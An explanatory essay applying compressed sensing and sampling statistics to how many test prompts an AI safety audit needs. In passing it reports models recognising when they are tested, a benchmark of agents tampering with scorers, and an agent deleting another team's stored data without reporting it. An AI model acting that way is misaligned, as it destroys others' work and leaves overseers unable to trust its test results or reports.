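# Compressed sensing and how many test prompts an AI audit needs

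## Auditing a model from a limited number of test prompts

An auditor tries to learn how a language model behaves by sending it prompts, grading the outputs, and inferring from the grades how it would respond to untested prompts. The audit depends mostly on this inference, because it can test only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads) could receive 10^500 different prompts that are only 100 tokens long.

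Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, deals with a similar problem. Around 2004, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho proved that a few well-chosen measurements can determine a large signal, such as an image or a recording, if the signal has a particular kind of simple description. The method is used in magnetic resonance imaging. If a language model's behaviour also had a simple description, an auditor could hope to infer its behaviour on untested prompts from a modest number of tested ones. To judge how much this would help, we first need to know what an auditor can conclude without that assumption.

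### Probes and the behaviour function

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that its safety tests help it decide whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards go with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Each test answers a narrow question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

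A *probe* is a single prompt given to the model, together with the graded output. The model's *behaviour function* assigns to every possible prompt a number the auditor cares about, such as the probability of a harmful answer, which is a probability because the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. Each probe gives some information about the function's value at one prompt, and the auditor has to infer the rest.

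The *evaluation distribution* is the mix of prompts from which the auditor draws probes, and the *deployment distribution* is the mix the model receives in real use. Anthropic's guide for developers recommends tests that mirror the real-world task distribution, including edge cases. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because people find new uses for a model after its release. Even a faithful copy of users' prompts may not be enough if the model can distinguish a test from real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic figures showing that, in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

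### Averaging, mapping and ruling out

The number of test prompts an auditor needs depends heavily on the goal, and auditors pursue at least three. One is to estimate the model's average failure rate over the whole mix of prompts. Another is to find out which kinds of prompt cause failures. The most ambitious is to rule out any serious failure.

An audit report can give an average, a map of where a model does better or worse, and evidence for ruling out a failure, all within a page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers the company's pre-release tests, gives an average result showing that the model responded harmlessly to single prompts slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did. It also maps the differences by topic, reporting that the shortfall came mainly from requests about illegal substances, and that in longer conversations the model improved on biological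 weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Finally, it states that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). How far that finding helps rule out such jailbreaks depends on how hard people searched and where.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, who writes on AI and biology, argues that safety evaluations are experiments and that readers should ask of them what a journal club asks of a biology paper: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does the measurement support? An average over a set of prompts supports a claim about that set, but it is much weaker evidence that the model does nothing terrible on other prompts.

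Judgements about the worst case can also change when the averages barely do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

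### What 1,000 probes establish

Suppose the auditor draws m prompts independently from the evaluation distribution and grades each output as a pass or a failure. The share of failures in the sample estimates p, the true failure rate over that distribution. The standard error of this estimate (the typical size of its error) is √(p(1 − p)/m), and the estimate is within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

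With 1,000 probes and a true failure rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. The margin of error is largest for a model that fails half the time, at about 3 points either way. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of probes, so halving it takes four times as many probes, and reducing it from 3 points to 0.3 takes 100,000 probes.

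Comparing two models takes more prompts than measuring one, because both estimates have error. If two models each fail about 5% of the time and each faces its own 1,000 prompts, a gap of less than about 2 points could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, for example, found that Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Opus 5 on election integrity, but within the margin of error.

The formula does not include the size of the prompt space or any assumption about how smoothly behaviour varies from one prompt to the next. Pollsters can use samples of similar size for small and large countries for the same reason. The 10^500 possible prompts are therefore no obstacle for an auditor who wants only an average.

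If m independent probes all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/m. If the failure rate is p, the chance that all m probes pass is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/m, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. The 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were higher than this bound, all m probes would pass less than 5% of the time.

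After 1,000 probes without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. Whether that is reassuring depends on how serious the failure is and how much traffic the model handles. A service that handles a million requests a day could pass this audit and still fail almost 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million probes without a failure. Some failures matter even when they are rarer than that, and a model may also behave differently under a condition that no tester thinks to include.

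Both counts hold only for the distribution the auditor sampled. Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up 1% of the evaluation distribution. The overall failure rate on that distribution is 0.2%, and 1,000 test prompts will produce no failures about one time in seven. The auditor would then report a failure rate below 0.3%, which is true for the test distribution. But if the same kind makes up 10% of prompts in real use, the model fails on 2% of them overall, nearly seven times the reported bound. More test prompts from the same distribution would estimate the 0.2% more precisely but would not correct the discrepancy.

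The probes also have to be independent. A thousand slight rewordings of one request are closer to a single probe repeated many times than to a thousand independent probes.

### The scale of a published test

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives an idea of how many tests an audit uses in practice. It is a public record of how models do on 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) cheat on ordinary work. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another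 team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It takes very few probes to tell those two apart, but models close together in the ranking are harder to separate. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as the square-root formula would give for 140 independent runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, which is just outside that interval, but its rate is also uncertain, so the order of the two models is less certain than the published figures suggest.

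The headline number is the mean over the 25 scenarios, so the evaluation distribution here is a list of 25 situations that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. Repeating a scenario five times pins down how the model behaves in that scenario. It adds little about a twenty-sixth. An office that gives its agents quite different work would need some further argument to carry the 4.1% over, and the benchmark cannot supply one by itself. (Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which at least guards against models that have seen the answers.)

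Testers usually search deliberately for failures that sampling would be slow to find. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break the safeguards of a range of models. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. That percentage describes the messages attackers chose to send, not the failure rate for ordinary users. Nearly three quarters of the participants never found a break, so one participant's failure to find one would have been weak evidence of safety. The 3/m rule can't be used to calculate how weak, because people hunting for a failure do not draw their prompts at random from a fixed mix.

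Mapping takes many probes simply because the auditor has to test every region of the map. If 1,000 probes are spread over 200 kinds of prompt, each kind gets five. If all five pass, the failure rate for that kind could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Giving each kind its own 1,000 probes would take 200,000, and dividing prompts into more kinds would raise that total in proportion. Automatic grading makes larger numbers practical, and Anthropic's developer guide recommends many questions with automatic grades over fewer with careful human ones, even though each question then gives a slightly weaker signal. But the number of kinds grows much faster than the number of probes an auditor can run. Ten yes-or-no features of a prompt (is it in English, does it pose as fiction, does it mention a medicine, and so on) already define 1,024 kinds, and twenty define more than a million.

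### The hope of needing fewer

This arithmetic treats every kind of prompt as a separate unknown, although testers expect some results to be related. A model that refuses a dangerous request in French will probably refuse it in Italian, so an auditor who sees one result learns something about the other. Compressed sensing offers a way to make such expectations precise, and sound is the easiest example.

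One second of CD-quality sound consists of 44,100 numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. A listener who knows nothing about the sound has to measure every number to know them all. But if the sound consists of three pure tones, like those of three tuning forks, the pitch and loudness of each tone are enough to describe the whole recording, even though the pressure keeps changing and is hardly ever zero.

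Mathematically, that description uses a *basis*, a fixed set of building-block functions whose weighted sums can produce any signal of the given kind. For the recording, the building blocks can be 44,100 pure tones at evenly spaced pitches, each weighted by its loudness. If the recording's three tones are among them and start in step, only three of the 44,100 weights are non-zero. A signal is *k-sparse* in a basis when at most k of its weights are non-zero, so this one is 3-sparse. Sparsity depends on the basis. If the building blocks are single instants instead, the same sound has tens of thousands of non-zero weights.

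A listener who already knew the three pitches could normally find their loudnesses from three pressure readings by solving three equations. Without knowing the pitches, the listener needs more readings, but the total can still be far below 44,100 under conditions given by the recovery theorems. Real sounds are seldom exactly sparse. A violin note contains a strong tone and a series of overtones, and if their weights fall off fast enough, a few of them approximate the note well. Such a signal is called *compressible*, which is often good enough in practice.

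In an audit, prompts correspond to instants, the behaviour function to air pressure, and a probe to a pressure reading. If a model's failure rate across the 1,024 kinds of prompt described earlier depends only on whether the prompt is in English and whether it is framed as fiction, four weights reproduce the entire table: a base rate, an effect for each feature, and an extra effect when the two occur together. The auditor would not know in advance which four of the 1,024 possible weights to look for, just as the listener did not know the pitches. If the theorems applied, though, a number of probes much nearer to four than to 1,024 might be enough to estimate the failure rate for every kind of prompt, with some allowance for noise in the grades.

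Compressed sensing could help most with mapping a model's behaviour across prompts. Estimating the average already takes few prompts. Compressed sensing helps rule out a dangerous behaviour only if that behaviour follows the same simple pattern as the rest, and there is no general reason to expect that it does. In the recording example, a click one instant long is spread thinly over every pure tone in the basis. A listener who assumes three tones and measures a few hundred instants will reconstruct the hum very well but miss the click unless one of the measurements falls on it.

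## What sparse-recovery theorems guarantee

Compressed sensing starts from a system with fewer equations than unknowns. The unknown signal is a list x of n numbers, usually its weights in some basis. An experimenter takes m measurements, with m much smaller than n, and each measurement returns one weighted sum of the n numbers plus some error. In matrix form,

y = Ax + z,

where y holds the m readings, z holds the errors, and A is a table of m rows and n columns containing the multipliers for each sum. In an audit, x would hold the weights of the behaviour function, y the graded outputs, and each row of A the values of all the basis functions at one prompt.

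Even without errors, such a system usually has infinitely many solutions. Knowing that x is sparse can cut them down to one.

### One non-zero entry among eight

Suppose x has eight entries and seven of them are zero. An experimenter who doesn't know which entry is non-zero or how large it is can determine all eight from two readings. The first is the sum of the entries, and the second is the sum after multiplying each entry by its position, from 1 to 8. If the readings are 5 and 30, the non-zero entry must be 5, because the zeros add nothing, and its position must be 30/5 = 6.

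This works for every 1-sparse signal. Two signals give the same readings exactly when their difference lies in the *null space* of A, the set of changes to the signal that leave every reading unchanged. Two 1-sparse signals differ in at most two places. If the difference is a at position i and b at another position j, a plain sum of zero requires b = −a. The position-weighted sum is then a(i − j), which is zero only if a is zero. So no two different 1-sparse signals give the same readings. *Compressed Sensing and Best k-Term Approximation* (Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore, 2009) gives the general result that 2k readings using successive powers of the position as multipliers can tell all k-sparse signals apart, however large n is.

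The method fails when its assumptions are slightly wrong. If the signal has a 1 at position 2 and another 1 at position 6, the readings are 2 and 8, and the calculation returns a single entry of 2 at position 4. The two readings are not enough to detect the error.

Noise is also a problem when the list is long. With a thousand entries and a value of 1 at position 700, a 1% error in the plain sum moves the answer to position 693. Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, discuss a close relative of this scheme that uses 2k consecutive Fourier readings. They call the problem "extraordinarily ill posed" because tiny errors in the readings lead to completely different answers. A practical method has to tolerate both imperfect sparsity and noise.

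### Choosing the candidate with the smallest total

For larger k, searching for the sparsest signal that fits the readings can be impractical. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 positions out of 1,000, and the search may have to try a large share of them.

*ℓ1 minimisation* avoids the search by picking, among all signals that fit the readings, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This sum is the ℓ1 norm, written ‖x‖₁. Linear programming solves the problem efficiently, and the experimenter doesn't need to know k. Minimising the sum of squares would be easier still, but it tends to spread the signal over all the entries, because many small squares add up to less than one large one. Candès and Wakin give an example of a sparse signal that ℓ1 minimisation recovers exactly from 60 readings, while the least-squares answer looks nothing like it.

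ℓ1 minimisation can still go wrong, and it does in the eight-entry example. The readings 5 and 30 also fit a signal with 2.5 at position 5 and 2.5 at position 7. Its absolute values add up to 5 as well, so the method has no reason to prefer the true signal. A third reading, which multiplies each entry by the square of its position, breaks the tie: the true signal gives 180 and the alternative gives 185.

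The *null space property* of order k rules out both ties and wrong answers. It requires that, for every non-zero list η in the null space and any k positions, the absolute values of η at those positions add up to less than the absolute values at all the other positions. In the tied example, the two candidates differ by 2.5, −5 and 2.5 at positions 5, 6 and 7. The property fails for k = 1 because 5 equals 2.5 + 2.5, and it would have to be smaller.

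To prove that the null space property is enough for exact recovery, let x be k-sparse, with all its non-zero entries in a set of positions T. Any other signal that fits the readings equals x + η for some non-zero η in the null space. Outside T, where x is zero, adding η increases the ℓ1 norm by the sum of the absolute values of η's entries there. Inside T, it can reduce the norm by at most the corresponding sum. The null space property makes the increase larger than the reduction, so every other signal that fits has a larger ℓ1 norm than x, and the minimisation returns x exactly.

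### Restricted isometry and the error bound

To deal with noise and imperfect sparsity, Candès and Tao introduced *restricted isometry*. The restricted isometry constant δ_k of a matrix A is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Ax‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖x‖₂²

holds for every k-sparse x, where ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The difference between two k-sparse signals is 2k-sparse, so if δ_2k is well below 1, the measurements roughly preserve the distance between any two k-sparse signals. Signals that are far apart then give readings that are far apart, and a little noise can't turn one into the other.

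The eight-entry scheme lacks this property. Its columns for positions 7 and 8 are (1, 7) and (1, 8), which point only one degree apart. An entry at position 7 therefore gives almost the same readings as a slightly smaller entry at position 8.

When the constant is small enough, restricted isometry implies the null space property, and it also limits the error. In the version that Candès and Wakin state, the errors in the readings have a total length of at most ε, and ℓ1 minimisation considers all signals that fit the readings to within ε. If δ_2k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the reconstruction x̂ satisfies

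‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₀ σ_k(x)/√k + C₁ε.

Here σ_k(x) is the *best k-term error*, the sum of all but the k largest absolute values of the entries of x. When δ_2k = 1/4, C₀ is at most 5.5 and C₁ is at most 6.

The noise term grows only in proportion to the noise. The constants are worst-case figures. In an example from Candès and Wakin with 512 unknowns, 256 measurements and 64 non-zero entries, the error was only about 1.3ε.

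The other term is zero for an exactly k-sparse signal. For other signals, it depends on how quickly the entries shrink. Suppose a signal has 1,000 entries of sizes 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and k is 25. The entries beyond the 25 largest add up to 0.038, so with C₀ = 5.5 and no noise, the error is at most 0.042, or 4% of the signal's length. If the sizes are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, those beyond the 25 largest add up to 3.7 and the bound is 4.0, about three times the signal's length. The theorem still holds, but guessing zero for every entry would also satisfy this bound.

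### How many measurements it takes

Random matrices usually have small isometry constants. If the entries of A are independent draws from a bell curve, or independent random signs (suitably scaled), the error bound applies with overwhelming probability as long as

m ≥ C k log(n/k),

where the constant C depends on the type of matrix. The chance of a bad draw shrinks exponentially as m grows.

In practice, about four measurements per non-zero entry often suffice. Candès and Wakin give the example of a one-megapixel image with 25,000 non-zero weights in a wavelet basis, whose building blocks are small localised ripples. ℓ1 minimisation recovered the image perfectly from 96,000 measurements.

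The number of measurements required depends on n only through a logarithm, which is useful to an auditor facing a very large set of possible prompts. With 25 non-zero weights, k log(n/k) is about 265 when n is a million and 610 when n is a trillion. It is 22 for the previous section's table of 1,024 kinds of prompt, which four weights reproduce. Even with 10^500 possible prompts and 100 non-zero weights, it is about 115,000. These figures leave out the constant C. An auditor would also have to reduce the largest problem to a manageable size first, because no computer could store a list of 10^500 unknowns.

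When the readings are random samples, the number needed has to include a logarithm because some sparse signals are zero at almost every point that might be sampled. For example, 100 evenly spaced tones out of 10,000 can add up to a sound that is silent at all but 100 of 10,000 instants. A listener who samples 400 instants at random has about one chance in 60 of hearing nothing. With 920 instants, which is k log n for k = 100 tones and n = 10,000 instants, the chance falls to about one in 16,000.

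Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, proved that no other design can do better than order k log(n/k) if it has to keep the ℓ1 error within a constant factor C of the best k-term error for every signal. For a fixed matrix, they count how many signals the readings can keep apart:

- Take a large collection of k-sparse signals made of zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least k places. Such a collection can have about (n/k)^(ck) members, for some constant c.
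- Surround each member with a small cloud of signals that differ from it by a little clutter. If two clouds overlapped after measurement, one set of readings would fit two very different signals and the method would fail on at least one of them.
- The readings have only m dimensions, and all the measured clouds lie in a region 4 + 2C times as wide as one cloud. At most (4 + 2C)^m of them fit without overlapping.
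- The collection therefore can't have more than (4 + 2C)^m members, and taking logarithms shows that m must be at least a constant times k log(n/k).

Do Ba and colleagues use a different argument to extend the bound to random matrices that only have to work three times out of four on any given signal. The bound concerns the information in the readings, so it holds even for a recovery method with unlimited computing power, as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out. Someone who could see the whole signal would need to store only its k largest entries and their positions. The logarithm in the bound accounts for the extra measurements needed when those positions are unknown.

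The lower bound assumes that the experimenter fixes all the measurements in advance. An auditor can read one answer before choosing the next prompt, and *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2012) cites adaptive methods that need only about k log log(n/k) measurements. But those methods rely on designing each new measurement freely. If every measurement must come from a fixed set of n Fourier waveforms, about k log(n/k)/log log n are still necessary. An auditor's prompts also come from a fixed set, so although the proof covers only the Fourier case, it is a reason not to expect a large saving from choosing prompts one at a time.

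### Checking a particular set of measurements

On the order of k log(n/k) measurements are usually enough to recover a k-sparse signal when the measurement matrix is random. That doesn't guarantee that a particular matrix will work, and a list of prompts that people wrote by hand isn't a random draw.

Bandeira, Dobriban and Mixon (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that checking whether a given matrix has the property is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every matrix unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The definition covers every set of k columns, and the number of such sets grows very quickly as k and the number of columns increase. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the result to approximate checks for every δ between 0 and 1. *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to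 Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of finding hidden clusters in random graphs, the worst-case error factor of any efficient estimate of the constant must grow without limit as k grows.

An easy but weak check of the condition δ_2k < 0.41 uses the overlap between columns of A. If the columns are scaled to length 1 and μ is the largest overlap (inner product) between any two of them, then δ_k is at most (k − 1)μ. But when n is much larger than m, some pair of columns must overlap by about 1/√m. With 1,000 measurements, the check can therefore confirm the condition only for k up to 7, whereas the four-to-one rule suggests that a random matrix of that size could handle about 250 non-zero entries.

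Another option is to construct a matrix by a fixed rule and prove that it works. For a long time, such proofs reached only k ≈ √m. Three later improvements raised the exponent above 1/2 by amounts that first show up in the 28th, 16th and 8th decimal places. *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3 − o(1))* (Kümmerle and Mixon, November 2026) raised it to 2/3. For a million measurements, the exponents 1/2 and 2/3 correspond to 1,000 and 10,000 non-zero entries, ignoring slower-growing factors. Random matrices do much better, with k nearly proportional to m.

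These constructions use carefully chosen multipliers that an auditor couldn't reproduce by writing prompts. Realistically, an auditor can get a guarantee only by drawing the prompts at random and accepting a small risk of a bad draw.

### A limit on squared error

The error bound has the length of the error on its left side and a sum of absolute values on its right. The sum can be much larger than the length of the same entries. If a signal has 10,000 leftover entries of 0.001 each, their length is 0.1 but their absolute values add up to 10. Dividing that sum by √k, with k = 25, still leaves 2.

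A more natural guarantee would limit the length of the error to at most C₀ times the length of what the best k-term approximation leaves out. Cohen and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all signals unless m is at least n/C₀², even when k = 1. With a million unknowns, handling one large entry therefore takes at least 10,000 measurements if C₀ = 10 and at least 250,000 if C₀ = 2.

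The difficulty comes from signals whose small entries cancel the effect of a large one on the measurements. Suppose the experimenter takes 1,000 measurements of a million unknowns. Then the null space contains a signal with an entry of 1 at some position and a remainder of length only about 0.03 spread over the other positions. All 1,000 readings of this signal are zero. A signal that is zero everywhere gives the same readings, so the method has to return zero for both. It misses the large entry completely, although the best one-term approximation would have been off by only 0.03. The bound with σ_k(x) still holds for this signal because the absolute values of so many tiny entries can add up to far more than 0.03.

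In an audit, the large entry could be a strong effect of some feature of the prompt, and the remainder could be many slight effects that together offset it on every tested prompt. This is very unlikely if the model does not depend on the test. Cohen and colleagues show that the guarantee in terms of length holds with high probability when the experimenter draws a random matrix after the signal is fixed, and that on the order of k log(n/m) measurements are enough.

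### Signals chosen before and after the measurements

Some theorems guarantee that, for each signal fixed before the measurements are drawn, a random draw works with high probability. Others guarantee that one good draw works for every signal, including one that someone chooses after studying the matrix. Computer scientists call these "for each" and "for all" guarantees.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection*, found that choosing the signal after the matrix, rather than before, can require more measurements under some measures of error but not others. They study noisy measurements of k-sparse signals with n entries. Order k log n measurements are enough to keep the length of the error vector small, whether the signal is chosen before or after the matrix. They are also enough to keep the error small in every entry, or to identify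 the non-zero entries, if the signal and noise are fixed beforehand. But if someone can choose both after seeing the matrix, no method achieves either of these last two goals more than half the time unless the number of measurements is at least of order k². For k = 100 and n = 1,000,000, k log n is about 1,400 and k² is 10,000.

| Aim | Signal fixed before | Signal chosen after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
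| Length of error within a multiple of the noise, k-sparse signals | k log n | k log n | Chen and colleagues |
| Small error in every entry, or finding the non-zero entries | k log n | at least k² | Chen and colleagues |
| Length of error within a multiple of the length left out, any signal | k log(n/m) | proportional to n | Cohen and colleagues |

An auditor mapping a model's behaviour wants to know which features of a prompt lead to failures, which is close to identifying the non-zero entries of a signal. Chen and colleagues also consider an intermediate case where the signal may depend on the matrix but the noise may not. In this case, about k log n log k measurements are enough to find the non-zero entries, provided the experimenter can mask chosen entries while measuring.

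Recovery guarantees for a signal fixed before the measurements don't cover a model developed after the test set became public, because that model is a signal chosen after the measurements. Its developers can read the prompts, and copies of the prompts can end up in its training data. Even if nobody at a company reads the prompts, the test influences which model the company releases if it trains several versions and picks the one with the best score.

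Guarantees that hold for every signal still apply, but they may be too weak to be useful. For example, a developer might patch the tested prompts one by one and leave similar prompts unchanged. The patched behaviour function would then have exceptions at isolated points, which a few smooth or broad basis functions can't describe. Its best k-term error may be large, in which case the bound allows a large reconstruction error.

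Reusing a test set does no harm if the models were developed independently of it. Cohen and colleagues show that a single fixed matrix can work for nearly all signals drawn from a given probability distribution. Auditors can also draw new prompts after the developer has frozen the model, so that the signal is fixed before the measurements are chosen.

Keeping the prompts private, as Gray Swan does, helps only partly, because published scores still reveal something about the test. *L2/L2-foreach sparse recovery with low risk* (2013) shows that if the person choosing the signal has s bits of information about the measurements, about k log(n/k) + s measurements are enough. A score published to the nearest 0.1% gives away at most about ten bits. If the result applied to audits, about 300 extra measurements would offset thirty published scores, but a leaked copy of the prompts would reveal far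 more than a test of ordinary size could offset.

### The argument for audits

The case for applying sparse recovery to audits depends on five premises. If all five hold, an auditor can estimate the whole behaviour function, with a known limit on the error, from not many more than k log(n/k) probes.

1. The behaviour function is fixed and does not change when someone tests it. The equation y = Ax + z has the same x in every reading, and the auditor wants to apply the result to the model's behaviour after the audit.
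2. The behaviour function is sparse or compressible in a known basis. Otherwise σ_k(x) can be so large that the bound is useless. The auditor also needs to know the basis to compute the reconstruction.
3. The probes have low *coherence* with that basis, meaning that they don't closely resemble individual basis functions, so each probe carries information about every weight.
4. The readings are linear with bounded noise. Each grade has to equal a weighted sum of the unknown weights plus an error, and the auditor needs a limit ε on the total size of the errors.
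5. A small average error is what the audit needs. The theorem limits the length of the error, which for a standard (orthonormal) basis corresponds to the root-mean-square error over all prompts. In a table of 1,024 kinds of prompt, a root-mean-square error of 2 percentage points could mean that the estimated failure rate is off by 64 points for one kind and exactly right for all the others.

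## What a single test prompt measures

Premises 3 and 4 concern how much each reading reveals about the weights and how much error it contains. With the random matrices in the recovery theorems, every reading depends on all the entries of the signal. A probe directly measures the behaviour function at only one prompt, and whether that reveals enough about the weights depends on the basis.

### Coherence

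Candès and Wakin define the coherence between a set of possible measurements and a basis as

μ = √n · max |⟨φ, ψ⟩|,

where φ is any of the measurements, ψ is any of the building blocks, both have length 1, and ⟨φ, ψ⟩ is their inner product. (The μ in the previous section compared columns of A with each other. This one compares measurements with building blocks.) For a probe, φ has a 1 at one prompt and zeros elsewhere, so the inner product is simply the value of ψ at that prompt.

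Coherence, μ, ranges from 1 to √n. If every building block is spread evenly over all n prompts, each has size 1/√n at every prompt, and μ = 1. Pure tones are spread this way, as are patterns based on yes-or-no features, such as one that is positive for English prompts and negative for all others. If each building block is a single prompt, its value at that prompt is 1, and μ = √n.

For a fixed k-sparse signal and noiseless readings at random points, ℓ1 minimisation almost always recovers the signal exactly if

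m ≥ C μ² k log n.

Candès and Wakin add that with substantially fewer readings, no method could succeed for most choices of points. So when μ = 1, point probes are about as good as measurements that mix everything. When μ = √n, the formula gives a number of probes larger than the number of prompts.

Many plausible building blocks lie between these extremes. If a block covers a share s of the prompts evenly, its value on each of them is 1/√(sn), so μ² = 1/s. The table shows the number of test prompts needed for a million prompts and ten non-zero weights, leaving out the constant C.

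| Share of prompts each block covers | μ² | μ² k ln n |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 138 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,382 |
| 1% | 100 | 13,816 |
| A single prompt | 1,000,000 | more than all the prompts |

The number of test prompts needed rises because, on average, only one random prompt in a hundred falls in a block that covers 1% of prompts. Radar engineers have the same problem. Goodman and Potter (2015), in *Pitfalls and possibilities of radar compressive sensing*, warn that a localised measurement will probably miss a localised signal completely.

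An auditor who knows where the narrow blocks are can draw more probes there. *Compressive Sensing for DoD Sensor Systems* (Gregg 2012), a report by the JASON group of scientists for the US Department of Defense, describes a version of the theorem with weighted sampling, which divides the square of a block's value at each point by the sampling weight. If half the probes go to the 1% of prompts that a narrow block covers, the factor of 100 falls to about 2. This works only if someone can identify that 1% beforehand.

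The count of k log n also carries a weaker guarantee than the error bound in the previous section, which covers all signals and tolerates noise. For point samples, the best proof of that stronger guarantee that Candès and Wakin could cite in 2008 needed on the order of k(log n)⁴ readings. With k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, that is about 364,000 instead of 138. They reported a general belief that a single logarithm is enough, but the number of readings an auditor calculates can depend heavily on which theorem they cite.

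Gregg gives an example in which astronomers used sparse recovery to fill in the part of a cosmic microwave background map that our galaxy hides. The map had about 500,000 pixels, but the most favourable theorem available required about 1.5 million samples even for a signal with a single component. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the filled-in map is right, though the map may still be useful.

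### Ten weights or ten failures

Suppose there are a million possible prompts (n) and the behaviour function has ten non-zero weights (k) in a Fourier-type basis, with each building block spread evenly over the prompts. Then k ln(n/k) is about 115, and if the readings are nearly exact, a few hundred random probes may be enough to reconstruct the model's behaviour on all million prompts.

Suppose that exactly ten of the million prompts cause a failure and that nothing distinguishes them from the rest. If the auditor tests m different prompts at random, the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − m/n)^10. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure therefore takes about 259,000 prompts, and a 95% chance of finding all ten takes about 995,000. With 300 prompts, the chance of missing all ten is 99.7%.

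Both functions are 10-sparse, but in different bases, and a function can't be very sparse in both. If the ten failing prompts have the value 1 and all other prompts have the value 0, each failing prompt contributes at most 1/√n = 0.001 to any Fourier-type weight, so no weight is larger than 0.01. The squared weights must have the same sum as the squared values, which is 10. Since no squared weight exceeds 0.0001, at least 100,000 weights are non-zero. The same argument in reverse shows that a function with only ten non-zero weights is non-zero on at least 100,000 prompts.

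For an auditor who sends one prompt at a time, "failures are sparse" and "behaviour is sparse in a useful basis" are opposite conditions. If a well-trained model rarely fails, its failures take many prompts to find, even with compressed sensing. Compressed sensing helps when failures follow a few broad patterns, which affect many prompts.

### Testing many prompts at once

Medical laboratories can find rare cases with fewer tests because they can mix samples. In *group testing*, which dates from a wartime proposal for screening soldiers for syphilis, a laboratory tests a mixture of many people's blood. A negative result clears everyone in the group, and after a positive one the laboratory tests each member separately. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade, 2023) gives the worst case for finding k positives among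 n people this way as 2√(nk) tests, with groups of √(n/k). Finding ten positives among a million people would take at most about 6,300 tests, in groups of 316. Repeatedly halving the positive groups takes even fewer. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) gives a maximum of log₂ n tests per positive, or about 200 in all.

An auditor could make the same saving if a single query came back positive exactly when at least one prompt in the group would cause a failure by itself. Pooled blood tests roughly work this way because infected blood is still infected after mixing. But joining 316 prompts produces a new, longer prompt, and the answer gives the behaviour function's value at that one point. The model might refuse the whole batch because of one request, or comply with a request it would have refused on its own. Even if it treated each prompt as it would alone, it would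 have to write 316 answers, so batching would save little computation.

Pooling has requirements even when the samples do mix. Gregg discusses a proposal to find carriers of a rare gene variant by sequencing pooled DNA and decoding the results with compressed sensing. The calculation relies on everyone contributing the same amount of DNA and on the chemistry amplifying each person's share equally. In the simplest random design, each pool contains about half the population.

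The closest experiments with neural networks pool the inputs to a classifier. Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, searched 48,800 images for the 0.1% that showed firearms. When they averaged the pixels of two images, the network found 92% of the firearm images, and with four images it found 64%. When they instead merged the images' internal features partway through the network, it found all the firearm images in groups of up to 16, and computation fell by as much as 73%. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to count the objectionable images in each pool, so that they could use compressed sensing to identify those images.

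These methods speed up a detector, whereas an auditor wants to know how a particular model behaves. Both teams trained their networks on pooled examples, and training a model under audit that way would change the behavior the auditor is trying to measure. Both also ran every image through the first layers separately, so they saved computation only in the later layers.

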